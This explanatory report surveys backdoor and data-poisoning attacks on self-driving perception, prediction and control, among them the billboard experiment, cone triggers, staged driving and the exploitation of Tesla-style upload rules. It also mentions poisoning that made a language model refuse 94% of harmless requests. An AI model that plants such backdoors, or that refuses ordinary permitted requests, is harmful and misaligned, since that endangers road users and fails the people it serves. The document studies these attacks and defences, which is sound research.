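A trained policy has no such entries. If a model has learned to steer left at a blue square, training has spread that rule over many numerical weights, which also help the car do other things. Deleting the planted clips from the dataset leaves the existing model unchanged. The developer can train again with better examples, or return to an older version and lose whatever else the new one learned.

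Retraining can help. Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetrical scenes, which reduced the share of unreachable destinations under attack by up to 11 percentage points and the share of unsafe paths by up to 3. But they knew which weakness they were trying to fix. Ordinary driving may not fix a backdoor the way it fixes a false traffic jam on a map. The next honest driver to go through the jam corrects it, but even a million honest drivers may not correct a backdoor triggered by a blue square if none of them passes one.

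## The experiment that put billboards beside traffic lights

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), from New York University, tested something very like the invented example of the blue square beside the lane line. The team put electronic billboards beside the traffic lights in a simulated town. A classifier trained there to recognize the lights also learned to rely on the billboards. When the pictures on the billboards changed, its accuracy fell from 98% to as low as 34%.

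The attacker in this experiment controls only the scene and never touches the dataset, and the labels are correct. Other clean-label attacks usually require more access. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), for example, the trigger is a real object such as a tennis ball or a phone, but the attacker also has to add training images with invisible digital changes. *Bait and Switch* seems to be the closest published test of poisoning training data by changing only the street scene.

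### How the attack works

Suppose a company has trained its traffic-light classifier in one town and wants to use it in another, where the lights look different. Its cars record images in the second town, people label each light as red, yellow or green, and the company retrains the classifier on those images.

In the bait stage, the attacker installs or rents electronic billboards near some of the lights. While the cars are collecting data, each billboard changes with its light and shows a dog at green, a cat at red and a fish at yellow. The labeller looks at the light and gives the correct colour. In the switch stage, after the company deploys the retrained classifier, the attacker changes which animal goes with which colour, so a classifier that treats the dog as evidence of green now gets false evidence.

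The team ran the experiment in CARLA, the simulator used for the T-shirt attack. They recorded 60 images a second and kept those taken within 35 metres of a light, because lights farther away are hard to see. The first town had 24 lights and supplied 10,400 images of each colour. The second had 37 lights and supplied 12,400 of each. The second town's total of 37,200 images is a small dataset, equal to little more than ten minutes of footage at that rate.

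The classifier was ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network with about 11 million adjustable weights, which the team modified to choose between three colours. After training in the first town, it was right 99.57% of the time there but only 65.51% in the second, so a company would have good reason to retrain it. Retraining on images without billboards raised its accuracy in the second town to 98.25%, even though the test images contained billboards. This control shows that billboards alone do not make the classifier fail.

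### What happened after the switch

The team then retrained the classifier with billboards at some or all of the 37 lights, chosen at random, and tested it with the animals swapped.

| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at other lights | Accuracy with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
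| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 33.89% | none left to test | 35% |

Three billboards, at 8% of the town's lights, caused errors in almost a quarter of the images from those lights. The classifier also made mistakes at junctions where it had never seen a billboard during training, so it had connected the animals with colours in general.

The figures for other lights are ambiguous, because the text presents them as results for new locations while the plot labels them "all locations". The two readings give similar results. If the figures are averages over all 37 lights, with equally many images from each, accuracy at the lights that had no billboard in training was about 86%, 76%, 76% and 64%.

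Accuracy fell only slightly between 9 and 18 poisoned lights, then dropped by 28 percentage points when all 37 had a billboard. A likely reason is that the classifier still had to use the lamps when some lights in the retraining data had no billboard, but no longer needed to when every light had one.

Even then, the classifier did not rely on the billboards alone. The swap paired every colour with the wrong animal, so a classifier that used only the animals would have scored 0%. This one scored about as well as random guessing.

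An accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the classifier made, and some are much more dangerous than others. In the swap the team describes for its test data, red lights were paired with the fish, which had stood for yellow, and green lights with the cat, which had stood for red. A car that followed the animals would stop at green lights and treat red ones as yellow. To make it drive through a red light, an attacker would show the dog, which had stood for green. Patel and colleagues describe this version but give no separate result for it.

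Developers often retrain only the last few layers of a network, and the team tested whether this would reduce the effect of the poisoning. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% after retraining 21% of the weights, 65.7% after retraining 42%, and 62.4% after retraining all of them. Freezing most of the network gave partial protection, and the frozen layers in AgiBot's robots might offer something similar.

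The choice of pictures mattered little. With a different set on the billboards at 18 lights, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%.

### Why the classifier learns from the billboard

The spurious correlations that clean-label poisoning relies on can also arise by accident. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training camera whose view includes the dashboard. Whenever the driver brakes at a red light, an indicator on the dashboard lights up. A policy that copies the driver can learn to brake when the indicator is on. This rule fits every recording but is useless on the road, because the indicator only comes on after somebody brakes.

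A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how this happens. Let the label *y* be +1 for go and −1 for stop. The traffic light has strength 1, so its input is *y*. The billboard has strength 3, perhaps because it fills more of the image, so its input is 3*y* while it agrees with the light. The classifier gives each input a weight and adds them up:

score = *w*₁ × light + *w*₂ × billboard.

A positive score means go and a negative one means stop.

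Both weights start at zero. For each example, training changes each weight in proportion to its input times the label, and the change gets smaller as the score improves. At a green light the inputs are 1 and 3 and the label is +1, so the weights change in the ratio 1 to 3. At a red light the inputs are −1 and −3 and the label is −1, so the minus signs cancel and the ratio is again 1 to 3. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so they keep this ratio however long training lasts.

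With weights of 1 and 3, the score at a green light during the bait stage is 1 + 9 = 10, and the classifier correctly outputs "go". After the switch, the billboard at a green light shows the picture for "stop", so the score is 1 − 9 = −8 and the classifier outputs "stop". At a red light after the switch, both terms have the opposite sign, so the score is −1 + 9 = 8 and the classifier outputs "go".

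A billboard of strength *b* would give 1 + *b*² before the switch and 1 − *b*² after it, so it outweighs the light whenever *b* is greater than 1. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about linear models that start from zero, where increasing a feature's scale also increases its first update.

Lights without billboards weaken the effect. If a share *q* of the lights has a billboard, the first update changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3*q* on average, and the score after the switch is proportional to 1 − 9*q*. The billboard then outweighs the light only if more than one light in nine has a billboard. That threshold depends on the invented strength of 3, but the direction agrees with the experiment, where accuracy was lowest when every light had a billboard.

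Examples in which the billboard contradicts the light would help more, although they work slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed almost the same classifier with a misleading feature that is sometimes wrong. Early updates give that feature weight because it is usually right. Later updates favour the reliable feature but shrink as the errors shrink, so the misleading feature's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would require training for roughly 1,000,000 steps in total.

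Real networks are more complicated than this, but a similar result has been proved for a small one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network that could get the right answer by combining two inputs or take a shortcut by using a third. The network learned the shortcut first. When the shortcut fitted nearly every example, it kept the network from learning the real rule, even with enough data to learn it had there been no shortcut. In simulations with more examples that contradicted the shortcut, the network eventually learned the real rule but kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. Honest data might therefore restore a poisoned model's normal performance without removing the backdoor.

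The billboard's effect also depends on what the classifier has already learned. The one in the experiment had trained on lights in the first town. In the two-input model, this means starting with a weight of, say, *c* on the light and zero on the billboard. If training then adds *k* to the light's weight and 3*k* to the billboard's, the score after the switch is *c* − 8*k*, so the billboard outweighs the light once *k* exceeds *c*/8. How large *k* gets depends on how much the classifier still has to learn, which was a lot in the second town, where it was initially wrong about a third of the time. A mature fleet policy that already reads almost every light correctly would probably change much less in response to the same images. It would be more vulnerable when its maker expands into a country where the lights look unfamiliar.

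### Obstacles outside the simulator

The team scored the classifier on individual images and did not use its output to drive a car. A real car can combine its readings of a light over several seconds. Combining readings hindered the T-shirt attack, but it would probably help less against a billboard that shows the same picture during the whole approach.

A map could be a better defence. If it shows where the lamp hangs, the car's software can cut out that part of the image and classify it separately, which excludes a billboard standing to one side. Lidar and radar are less useful because they measure distance and movement rather than the lamp's colour, but they could still detect moving cross traffic. The experiment did not include any of these checks.

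The attacker also needs a billboard at each chosen light and a way to keep it synchronised, and the billboards must be running while cars are collecting data. Three billboards had a large effect in a town with 37 lights. If the effect depends on the share of lights that are poisoned, an attacker would need about 8,000 billboards to do the same to a company that trains on 100,000 lights.

A person waiting at the junction might also notice that a dog appears with every green light, and so might a labeller who looks through a few dozen images from the same place. Automatic filters might find the pattern too.

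Patel and colleagues do not report how well the poisoned classifier read traffic lights without billboards nearby, so it is unclear whether ordinary tests would have exposed the problem before release.

### Shortcuts in newer driving models and robots

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on real roads or with a current end-to-end model, a single trained system that turns camera images into driving decisions. However, there is much newer evidence that driving and robot policies learn spurious correlations when no one is attacking them.

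*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) trained a driving planner in CARLA to imitate an expert program. The expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was free, so in every recording a car that had begun to turn had a clear road. The planner learned to use the car's angle as a sign that it could go. Turning the car by 10 to 15 degrees made the planned speed jump to normal driving speed, despite oncoming traffic. The expert's behaviour had been correct each time, just as the labels were in the billboard experiment. But this planner received exact object positions from the simulator and no camera images, so the result provides little evidence about how easily a picture on a billboard could have the same effect.

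Experiments with physical robots come closer to that. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on 100 demonstrations per task, with or without irrelevant objects placed in the background to mislead it. With those objects, the success rate of plain imitation learning fell from 5 in 10 to 1 in 10 at lifting a carrot, and from 2 in 10 to none at pulling a pot. There were few trials, and some of the decline may be due to clutter, since the experiment had no control like the clean classifier that the New York team tested with billboards.

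Xing and colleagues took π0, a large VLA with extensive pretraining, and trained it further on one task filmed only from the left and another filmed only from the right. When they then asked for a task from the other viewpoint, the robot often ignored the instruction and did the task it had seen from that viewpoint. It succeeded in 20% of trials. After the team added a modest amount of data showing a third object from both sides, the success rate rose to 75% and the robot no longer chose its task by viewpoint.

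*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that additional robot data reduces shortcuts only when it introduces the relevant variation. In the billboard experiment, that means images of the dog beside a red light.

End-to-end driving models may be more exposed than the classifier in one respect, because when they learn by imitation, the label records only that the driver stopped, not that the light was red. Anything in view that tends to appear when the driver stops can help predict stopping, including a billboard. But the brake lights of the car in front and the movement of cross traffic can also help predict it, and these genuine cues compete with the planted one.

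It is also hard to find out which cue a model uses. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that if a false cue always accompanies the true cause in the training data, statistics from that data cannot separate them. Asking the model to explain itself is not reliable either. In an example from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a driving model correctly reasoned that it should stay stopped at a red light with pedestrians present, but after researchers altered text in its input, its planned path no longer followed that reasoning. As recently as November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) described shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

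A carmaker could learn more by repeating the billboard experiment on a copy of its own model. It could add the animals to recorded clips, retrain the copy, then swap the animals and check whether the car still stops at red.

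## Cones, manoeuvres and road patches as hidden triggers

The billboard attack used the street both to poison the classifier and to set off the fault. In most other physical backdoor attacks on driving systems, somebody sets off the fault on the street by placing an object or driving a manoeuvre, but the poison that created the backdoor came from elsewhere, usually an edited file. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on three layers of a driving system: perception, which finds lanes and vehicles in the sensor data; prediction, which estimates where those vehicles will go; and control, which turns the planned path into steering, throttle and braking.

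### Two traffic cones and a false lane line

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used a pair of traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and the other lying beside it, in the neighbouring lane close to the lane line. Cones look natural on a road, but the team found no pair like this in the common driving datasets they inspected, so ordinary images would rarely conflict with what a model learned about it.

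The team edited the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public dataset, for a poisoning rate of 0.6% to 2.8%. In the simpler version of the attack, they also changed the labels so that the lane line veered in the wrong direction. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs on the poisoned data.

The error was measured as the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lane. With 20 poisoned images, the cones turned the detected lane by 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the detector. Detectors trained on clean data were only 1 to 3 degrees off on images with cones. Raising the number of poisoned images to 100 added at most 5 degrees. Without cones, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as the clean ones. A car that followed a 20-degree error in a straight line would move half a lane sideways within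 about five metres.

This attacker controls both the dataset and the labels. Han and colleagues have in mind a dishonest data vendor or a company that labels images for carmakers.

### A label that is correct until the image shrinks

A reviewer might notice a lane line drawn in the wrong place, so the team designed a second version of the attack in which the labels look correct. Detectors shrink images before training on them, and the shrunken image depends more on some of the original pixels than on others. By slightly changing the more influential pixels, an attacker can make an image that looks normal at full size but becomes a different picture when shrunk.

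A labeller sees a road that bends right, with no cones, and correctly labels it as a right-hand bend. The detector trains with that label on the shrunken picture, which contains the cones and a road that bends left. The team prepared these images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends. The cones then turned the detected lane by 21 to 35 degrees.

Han and colleagues call this a clean-annotation attack, but the label is correct only for the image that people check, not for the shrunken version that the model learns from. In the billboard experiment, the label was correct for both. The attacker needs to know which shrinking function the developer uses, but this is a small obstacle because four functions covered 20 of the 21 open-source detectors the team examined, and an attacker could prepare a batch of images for each. A developer who inspected the shrunken images would have a good chance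 of catching the attack.

### Cones on real roads

The team also tried real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road, using a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned vehicle. In one run, the smaller vehicle's detector mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. The team published pictures and videos but no count of how often the attack worked.

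Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested a backdoor with real cones. They used an image generator to add small cones or patches of mud to 10% of the training images, where the detector was most sensitive, and changed the lane labels. They then took 100 photos of real cones on closed roads, by day and night. On these photos, the attack success rate was 57%, measured over points along the lane lines rather than whole images. The backdoor therefore carried over fairly well from generated cones to real ones, on roads that were not in the detector's training data. The test did not use the detector's output to drive a car.

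The backdoor was also hard to remove. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate on edited images only from 74% to 64%. Disabling 400 of the 512 neurons in the detector's last convolutional layer reduced it to 16%, but also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 21%. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anything odd in poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

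### Nearby cars as the trigger

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of nearby vehicles and a map of the lanes, and estimates where each vehicle will be a few seconds later. The car's planning software uses these estimates to decide, for example, whether it is safe to change lanes.

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) used a rare movement of the closest car, but one a real car could perform, as a trigger. When it occurs, the poisoned model predicts the wrong path for that car, such as a turn towards the autonomous vehicle.

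The attacker poisons the training examples without openly including this movement. They bend the lanes on the map and adjust the recorded paths to follow them, so each car still appears to stay on its road and the example looks plausible to an inspector. Every training example changes the model's weights, and a program searches for bends that change them in a way that closely matches the effect of the trigger and its false future.

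Pourkeshavarz and colleagues presented the attack at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024. They measured how poisoning 5% of the training examples changed the average distance between the predicted and actual end points. The HiVT and TNT models predicted three seconds ahead, and PGP and LaPred predicted six.

| Predictor | Clean model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
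|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.96 m | 1.04 m | 5.21 m |
| TNT | 1.73 m | 2.13 m | 5.35 m |
| PGP | 1.55 m | 1.71 m | 3.69 m |
| LaPred | 2.24 m | 2.31 m | 4.89 m |

An urban lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so an extra error of four metres could place a car in the wrong lane. An odd movement might confuse a clean model too, so the team also compared clean and poisoned models on the same triggered scenes. They counted the attack as successful if the poisoned model's error exceeded the clean model's by more than a metre. It succeeded in 83% to 93% of scenes for the models in the table. The errors were measured on recorded traffic, and no car acted on the predictions.

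The attacker needs access to the dataset but not to the victim's model. The team always designed the poison on a model other than the victim's. In a test on HiVT, the success rate, measured by average error along the path, fell from 91% to 86% when the attacker had only half of the training data.

### A braking car and a vanishing rider

Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, tested simpler triggers, such as a car that brakes. The trigger worked even when that car was behind the one whose path the model was predicting, where it should have little influence. After the team altered 5% of the training scenes, the trigger raised the average end-point error from 8.1 to 16.4 metres when the planted response was braking, and from about 8 to 11.7 metres when it was a right turn.

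These results needed a trigger that combined braking with position. Position alone worked badly because the dataset already contained many cars in the same place without the planted response. Those scenes conflicted with the poisoned examples and increased the model's errors on ordinary traffic. An innocent driver in that position could also set off the trigger.

The team found that no automatic defence they tried was better than having people inspect random samples of the data. A later abstract, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, proposes a defence for use on the road that measures how much weight the predictor gives each nearby vehicle and ignores any with an abnormally high weight. This reportedly makes attacks less successful without worsening predictions on clean data. It would still need careful testing, because a car braking hard just ahead should also get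 a high weight.

*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that generate video of what will happen next on the road. Each poisoned clip has eight frames. The attacker edits an oncoming rider into the first four and leaves the last four, which the model is trained to predict, as the camera recorded them. The rider therefore vanishes halfway through the clip, and the model learns to predict a road without the rider.

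### Why near misses matter

A trigger made of ordinary traffic can be too easy to set off. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to drive in the MetaDrive simulator. They poisoned 10% of the training data, changing both the recorded actions and the rewards, to make an agent swerve left when two cars overtook it at the same time, one on each side. On easy routes, the poisoned agent always reached its destination when the trigger was absent and never reached it when the trigger was present.

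At first, the agent also swerved when only one car overtook. It failed every such test, so its developer would probably have noticed the problem within minutes of ordinary driving. The team then added recordings of correct driving while one car overtook, as many as there were poisoned recordings. The failure rate in these tests fell to between 0% and 11%, depending on the difficulty of the route. Someone who poisoned a real fleet might not need to supply these recordings, because single cars often overtake in ordinary traffic.

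Plain imitation learning was less vulnerable on the hardest routes. The imitation agent failed in 31% of runs with the trigger, compared with 25% for a clean agent without the trigger. This is weak evidence of protection, since the agent already drove poorly. On easy routes, the trigger made the agent fail in 90% of runs.

### How altered logs make a controller overreact

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, attacked the layer that operates the pedals and steering. One of their targets was the PID controller, which is common in vehicles and factories. In adaptive cruise control, it compares the distance to the car in front with the desired distance. If *e* is the difference, the controller's command is

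*K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × (sum of *e* over time) + *K*_d × (rate of change of *e*).

The three *K* values determine how the car responds. Engineers can calculate them from logs of earlier commands and the vehicle's movements. The team also attacked LQR, a controller that can use several measurements, such as distance and relative speed.

A controlled car responds more strongly to disturbances at some frequencies than at others, just as gentle pushes have a large effect on a playground swing if they come at the right rhythm. Engineers call the largest amplification at any frequency the H∞ norm. A well-tuned controller keeps this norm low, so that a small disturbance in the traffic ahead stays small.

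The attacker uses a program to make small changes to the log. The program calculates how each change would affect the *K* values, and through them the peak amplification, then adjusts the log step by step to raise that peak. It limits what share of entries it alters and by how much. It also rejects any change that would make the car unstable, because engineers would immediately discard a controller that did so. In one lane-keeping test, the team altered 10% of the entries by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset. The peak rose from 0 to 7.96 decibels, meaning the controlled car amplified a disturbance at the peak frequency about 2.5 times.

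### Crashes, lane departures and a search that mostly missed them

The cruise-control test was run in CARLA with three cars in a line, the attacker in front, an ordinary car in the middle and the victim last. The attacker repeatedly slowed down and sped up at the frequency that the poisoned controller amplified. The middle car followed these changes and passed them on to the victim. In one example, the cycle took about 11 seconds. The victim kept braking after the others had begun to accelerate, then sped up when they braked. It hit the middle car with a speed difference of 19 km/h, while the attacker's car was undamaged.

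With accelerations of 3.5 to 5 m/s², the attack caused a crash in every run for both PID and LQR controllers. This is hard driving, since at 5 m/s² a car goes from 0 to 100 km/h in under six seconds. With accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the crash rate was 33% for PID and 78% for LQR. Clean controllers never crashed. Moderate random errors in the attacker's manoeuvre did not change the number of crashes.

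For lane keeping, the trigger is a row of patches on the road. As the car drives past, they disturb its estimate of the lane centre at regular intervals, which creates the right rhythm. Burbano and colleagues chose a disturbance just strong enough to bring a car with a clean controller to the lane line. The same disturbance pushed 62% of the car's width (about 1.3 metres) across the line with a poisoned PID controller, and 43% with a poisoned LQR controller.

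The team repeated the cruise-control attack in a laboratory with two small robots travelling at 1 m/s. When the leading robot changed its speed by 0.25 m/s, the robots collided in half of the runs. Larger changes caused a collision every time. The team had installed the poisoned controller themselves, so this part of the experiment tested the trigger but not how an attacker could get altered logs to a manufacturer.

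They also tested whether Acero, a standard search tool, would find the danger. Acero controls the leading car and searches for manoeuvres that cause a crash. It found one crash in 30 runs against the poisoned PID controller and none in another 30 against the LQR controller. At every step, Acero chooses the action that most reduces the time to collision, whereas this attack first has to increase that time.

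So the backdoor that Acero missed may still be easy to find by other methods. A PID controller has only three adjustable values, and an engineer with a model of the vehicle can calculate its response at every frequency, which should reveal a large peak. Checking a neural network with millions of weights is harder.

### A limit on amplification

The simpler of the team's two defences, regularisation, penalises large values during tuning. It reduced the peak amplification of the poisoned PID cruise controller from 3.3 to 0.93 decibels. It had no effect on the LQR cruise controller, whose peak stayed at 14.31 decibels, about five times the disturbance. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities in the calculation, so the final controller can still have a sharp peak.

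The team therefore developed a robust-optimisation defence for LQR. It assumes that the log may be false, but that no entry is wrong by more than a fixed amount ε. The real log must then be somewhere within a known range around the recorded one. The method looks for a controller *K* that performs as well as possible on the recorded log while meeting a safety condition for the whole range:

minimise cost(*K*), subject to peak amplification < γ for every possible error of size ε or less.

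γ is the highest amplification the engineers will accept. There are infinitely many possible errors, so a computer cannot check them one by one. The team used a theorem called the matrix S-lemma to replace the conditions for all these errors with a single condition that standard software can handle. If the result satisfies that condition, the limit γ holds even for errors that nobody has simulated.

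In the team's test, the protected controller responded to most frequencies almost as the clean one did, and the attack no longer produced a large peak. The guarantee holds only if the attacker changes entries by no more than ε, but if engineers choose a very large ε, they may find no controller that meets the limit and still drives well.

### What an attacker could stage

Unlike the poison, all the triggers except *BadDreamer*'s edited rider are things a person could place on a road or do with a car.

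| Attack | How the poison entered | Could staging alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cones with false lane labels | Edited images and labels | The images, but not the labels |
| Cones hidden by image shrinking | Edited pixels | No |
| Unusual movement with altered maps | Edited maps and paths | No |
| Braking car | Edited recordings | Possibly |
| Two cars overtaking together | Edited recordings, actions and rewards | The traffic, but not the actions or rewards |
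| Rhythmic driving or road patches | False measurements in logs | No |

Every attacker in the experiments had dataset-level control, and some also controlled labels. Someone trying to poison a lane detector from the street could put out real cones, but the labeller would still draw the correct line. If the cones appeared only at real left-hand bends, every label would be correct, as in the blue-square example, but Han and colleagues did not test this. If the fleet learns by imitation, a car owner could put out cones and steer the wrong way beside them, which requires control of the attacker's own device.

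The controller attack is even harder to stage. It requires false measurements, and driving strangely in front of a test car doesn't produce them, because the log still correctly records how the car responds to its pedals. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the false measurements could come from a compromised data logger in a test vehicle or from a corrupt data supplier. A car owner who broke into their own logger could falsify only that car's data, which would matter more if the manufacturer tuned its controllers on just a few cars.

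Prediction is the layer most vulnerable to staged driving, because nobody has to label the recordings and the correct answer is whatever the other car did next. Messaoud and colleagues point out that attackers could record themselves driving both the trigger and the response. If two attackers drove near a fleet car, and one braked while the other, just ahead, turned right, the recording would be genuine and correctly labelled.

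No one appears to have tried this, and it would take a lot of driving. The nuScenes dataset has about 32,000 training sequences for this task, so poisoning 5% of them would take 1,600 staged scenes, or about 133 hours at five minutes each. A commercial fleet probably trains on far more data.

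## Tesla's upload rules and the staging of scenes that meet them

Tesla's cars search for unusual scenes to upload, so Tesla, at least, does not train on a representative sample of what its cars record. The estimate of 1,600 staged scenes assumes that makers do train on such a sample. A staged scene that meets an upload rule competes only with the genuine clips that meet the same rule, and on some days there may be very few of those.

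Tesla has patented one such rule. The European Patent Office granted *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) in May 2025, more than five years after the application. The inventor, Andrej Karpathy, a former senior director of AI at Tesla, describes a "trigger classifier" that decides what a car uploads and is unrelated to a backdoor trigger. codecompass00's blog post *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* quotes an interview in which Karpathy said that engineers try to catch "scenarios that are basically rare", because a network struggles with situations missing from its training data.

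### How a trigger classifier chooses a clip

Suppose the driving network has trouble with loose tyres on the road. Engineers collect a few hundred images, some with tyres and some without, and run them through a copy of the network. A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers. The engineers take the list from an inner layer, such as the second to last, and train a small classifier to recognise tyres from it. In its simplest form, the classifier calculates

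score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*,

where the *h* values are the numbers from the inner layer, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. In Karpathy's example, scores run from −1 to +1 and the threshold is 0.5, so a scene that scores 0.7 passes.

The car already calculates the inner layer as it drives, so the test needs little extra computation. The inner layer also holds details that the network's final output leaves out. The test can run whether a person or the software is driving.

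A high score may not be enough to trigger an upload, because engineers can add conditions on the location, time of day, weather, steering angle or braking, or require that the self-driving feature has recently disengaged. They can also limit a car to one upload every 30 minutes, or keep only the highest-scoring of the clips recorded in the same place within ten minutes.

If enough cars send clips of the same thing from one place, the server can also instruct other cars nearby to run the same classifier, or to upload what they see regardless of the classifier's score. Karpathy's example is an obstruction on a motorway slip road. If somebody had put the obstruction there on purpose, the first few uploads would trigger many more.

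A person or a more accurate model then checks that the clips show tyres, and engineers add the ones that do to the existing training data.

### What Tesla has said since

The patent does not prove that Tesla uses the method. It dates from 2019 and mostly describes a network that detects lanes and objects, whereas Tesla now describes FSD as learning to imitate human driving.

Tesla's later statements fit the general idea. EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving* summarises an October 2025 presentation by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, and mentions "smart data triggers" that capture rare cases. According to Teslarati, Elluswamy said that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day and that data pipelines select the most valuable samples. The release notes for FSD 14.3 also mention searching fleet data for infrequent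 events. These sources don't show which scenes Tesla's cars are currently set to capture, or whether a classifier on an inner layer still selects them.

Tesla has kept pursuing the patent, and the United States granted its version on 10 November 2026, according to Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train its AI*, a page on a patent-tracking site. The American claim adds the condition that the trigger classifier scores a scene only if the driving network "cannot make a predetermined classification". A staged tyre would therefore work only if the small classifier recognised it as a tyre and the large network failed to classify it.

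Other makers also retrain continuously. In *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Motional's chief executive, Major (2025), recommends "structured and continuous training cycles" for driving AI, but this does not show that Motional's cars use an upload rule like Tesla's.

### Ten staged clips in a million

Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 clips a day, and a rule for loose tyres uploads 50 genuine clips. If attackers stage ten more scenes and each triggers the rule, the staged clips make up 0.001% of recorded clips but 17% of uploaded clips (10 of 60).

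Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, call the ratio of these two shares the enrichment factor. Here it is about 16,700. If *S* is the fraction of staged clips that pass the rule and *b* the fraction of all clips that pass, the factor is

*E* = *S* / *b*.

*S* cannot exceed 1, so *E* cannot exceed 1/*b*. A rule that keeps half of all clips can at most double the attacker's share, while one that keeps 60 in a million can multiply it by up to 16,700. If the maker instead chose 60 clips a day at random, it would pick a staged clip about once every four and a half years.

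If only two of the attackers' ten scenes pass, they still supply 2 clips in 52, or 4%. A larger number of genuine clips would weaken the attack. A rule for something common, such as cars that cut in, might upload 50,000 clips a day, and ten staged ones would then make up 0.02%. A big fleet also dilutes the staged clips. Five hundred years of driving is about 526 million clips of 30 seconds, and if tyres are equally frequent in them, the rule uploads about 26,000 genuine tyre clips a day. The ten staged ones would be 0.04% of the upload. The attack is dangerous when a scene is so rare that even a huge fleet finds only a few dozen examples.

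The 17% is a share of one day's upload, and Karpathy describes merging new clips with older data. Added to six million older clips, the ten staged clips would be 0.00017% of the training set. If few of the older clips show tyres, the staged ones would still be a large part of what the model learns about them.

The genuine clips also make a false cue harder to teach. If the attackers put a blue square beside each of their tyres, the other 50 clips still show drivers steering around tyres without one.

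But selection can also remove evidence against a false cue. Suppose the fleet passes traffic cones 10,000 times in a day without incident, and the rule uploads only clips with hard braking. Those 10,000 clips stay in the cars. If attackers then stage ten scenes in which a car brakes hard beside a cone, almost every cone clip that arrives that day will show hard braking. Uneventful clips normally make a common object a poor cue, but only if they reach training. This is an inference from how selection works, not an experimental result. Older data with many uneventful cone clips would probably prevent the problem.

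Ren and colleagues measured enrichment in a different field, the selection of training examples for language models. In their attack, a data supplier wrote several versions of each harmful example, scored them with a copy of the selection program and submitted the highest-scoring version that was still harmful. With one program, this tailoring raised the enrichment factor for examples that taught refusal from 1.21 to 6.07, and the trained model then refused 94% of harmless requests. The same program selected none of the examples that taught insecure code. Another program selected the tailored refusals roughly in proportion to their share of the pool, with a factor of 0.93, but enriched the insecure code by a factor of 6.67, the maximum for a program that keeps the top 15%. A selection rule that excludes one kind of poison may therefore favour another.

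### Images altered to look uncertain

Many developers choose training data by active learning, in which a model picks out the unlabelled examples it would gain most from having labelled. Usually these are the examples it is least sure about. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the *p* values are the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A model that is split evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. The condition in Tesla's American patent, that the driving network cannot classify what it sees, is similar in spirit.

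*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on active learning called ALA. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model classify any image with a faint striped pattern as a chosen class, such as "ship". The attacker searches the incoming unlabelled images for real ships, starting with the images for which the model's predictions are least certain. A program makes many variants of each ship image by adding noise, blurring it or changing the brightness, and puts the stripes on every variant. It keeps the variant with the highest entropy, makes new variants of that one and repeats this up to 15 times. The finished images go back into the pool. The model then selects many of them for labelling because its predictions for them are uncertain, and human labellers correctly mark them as ships.

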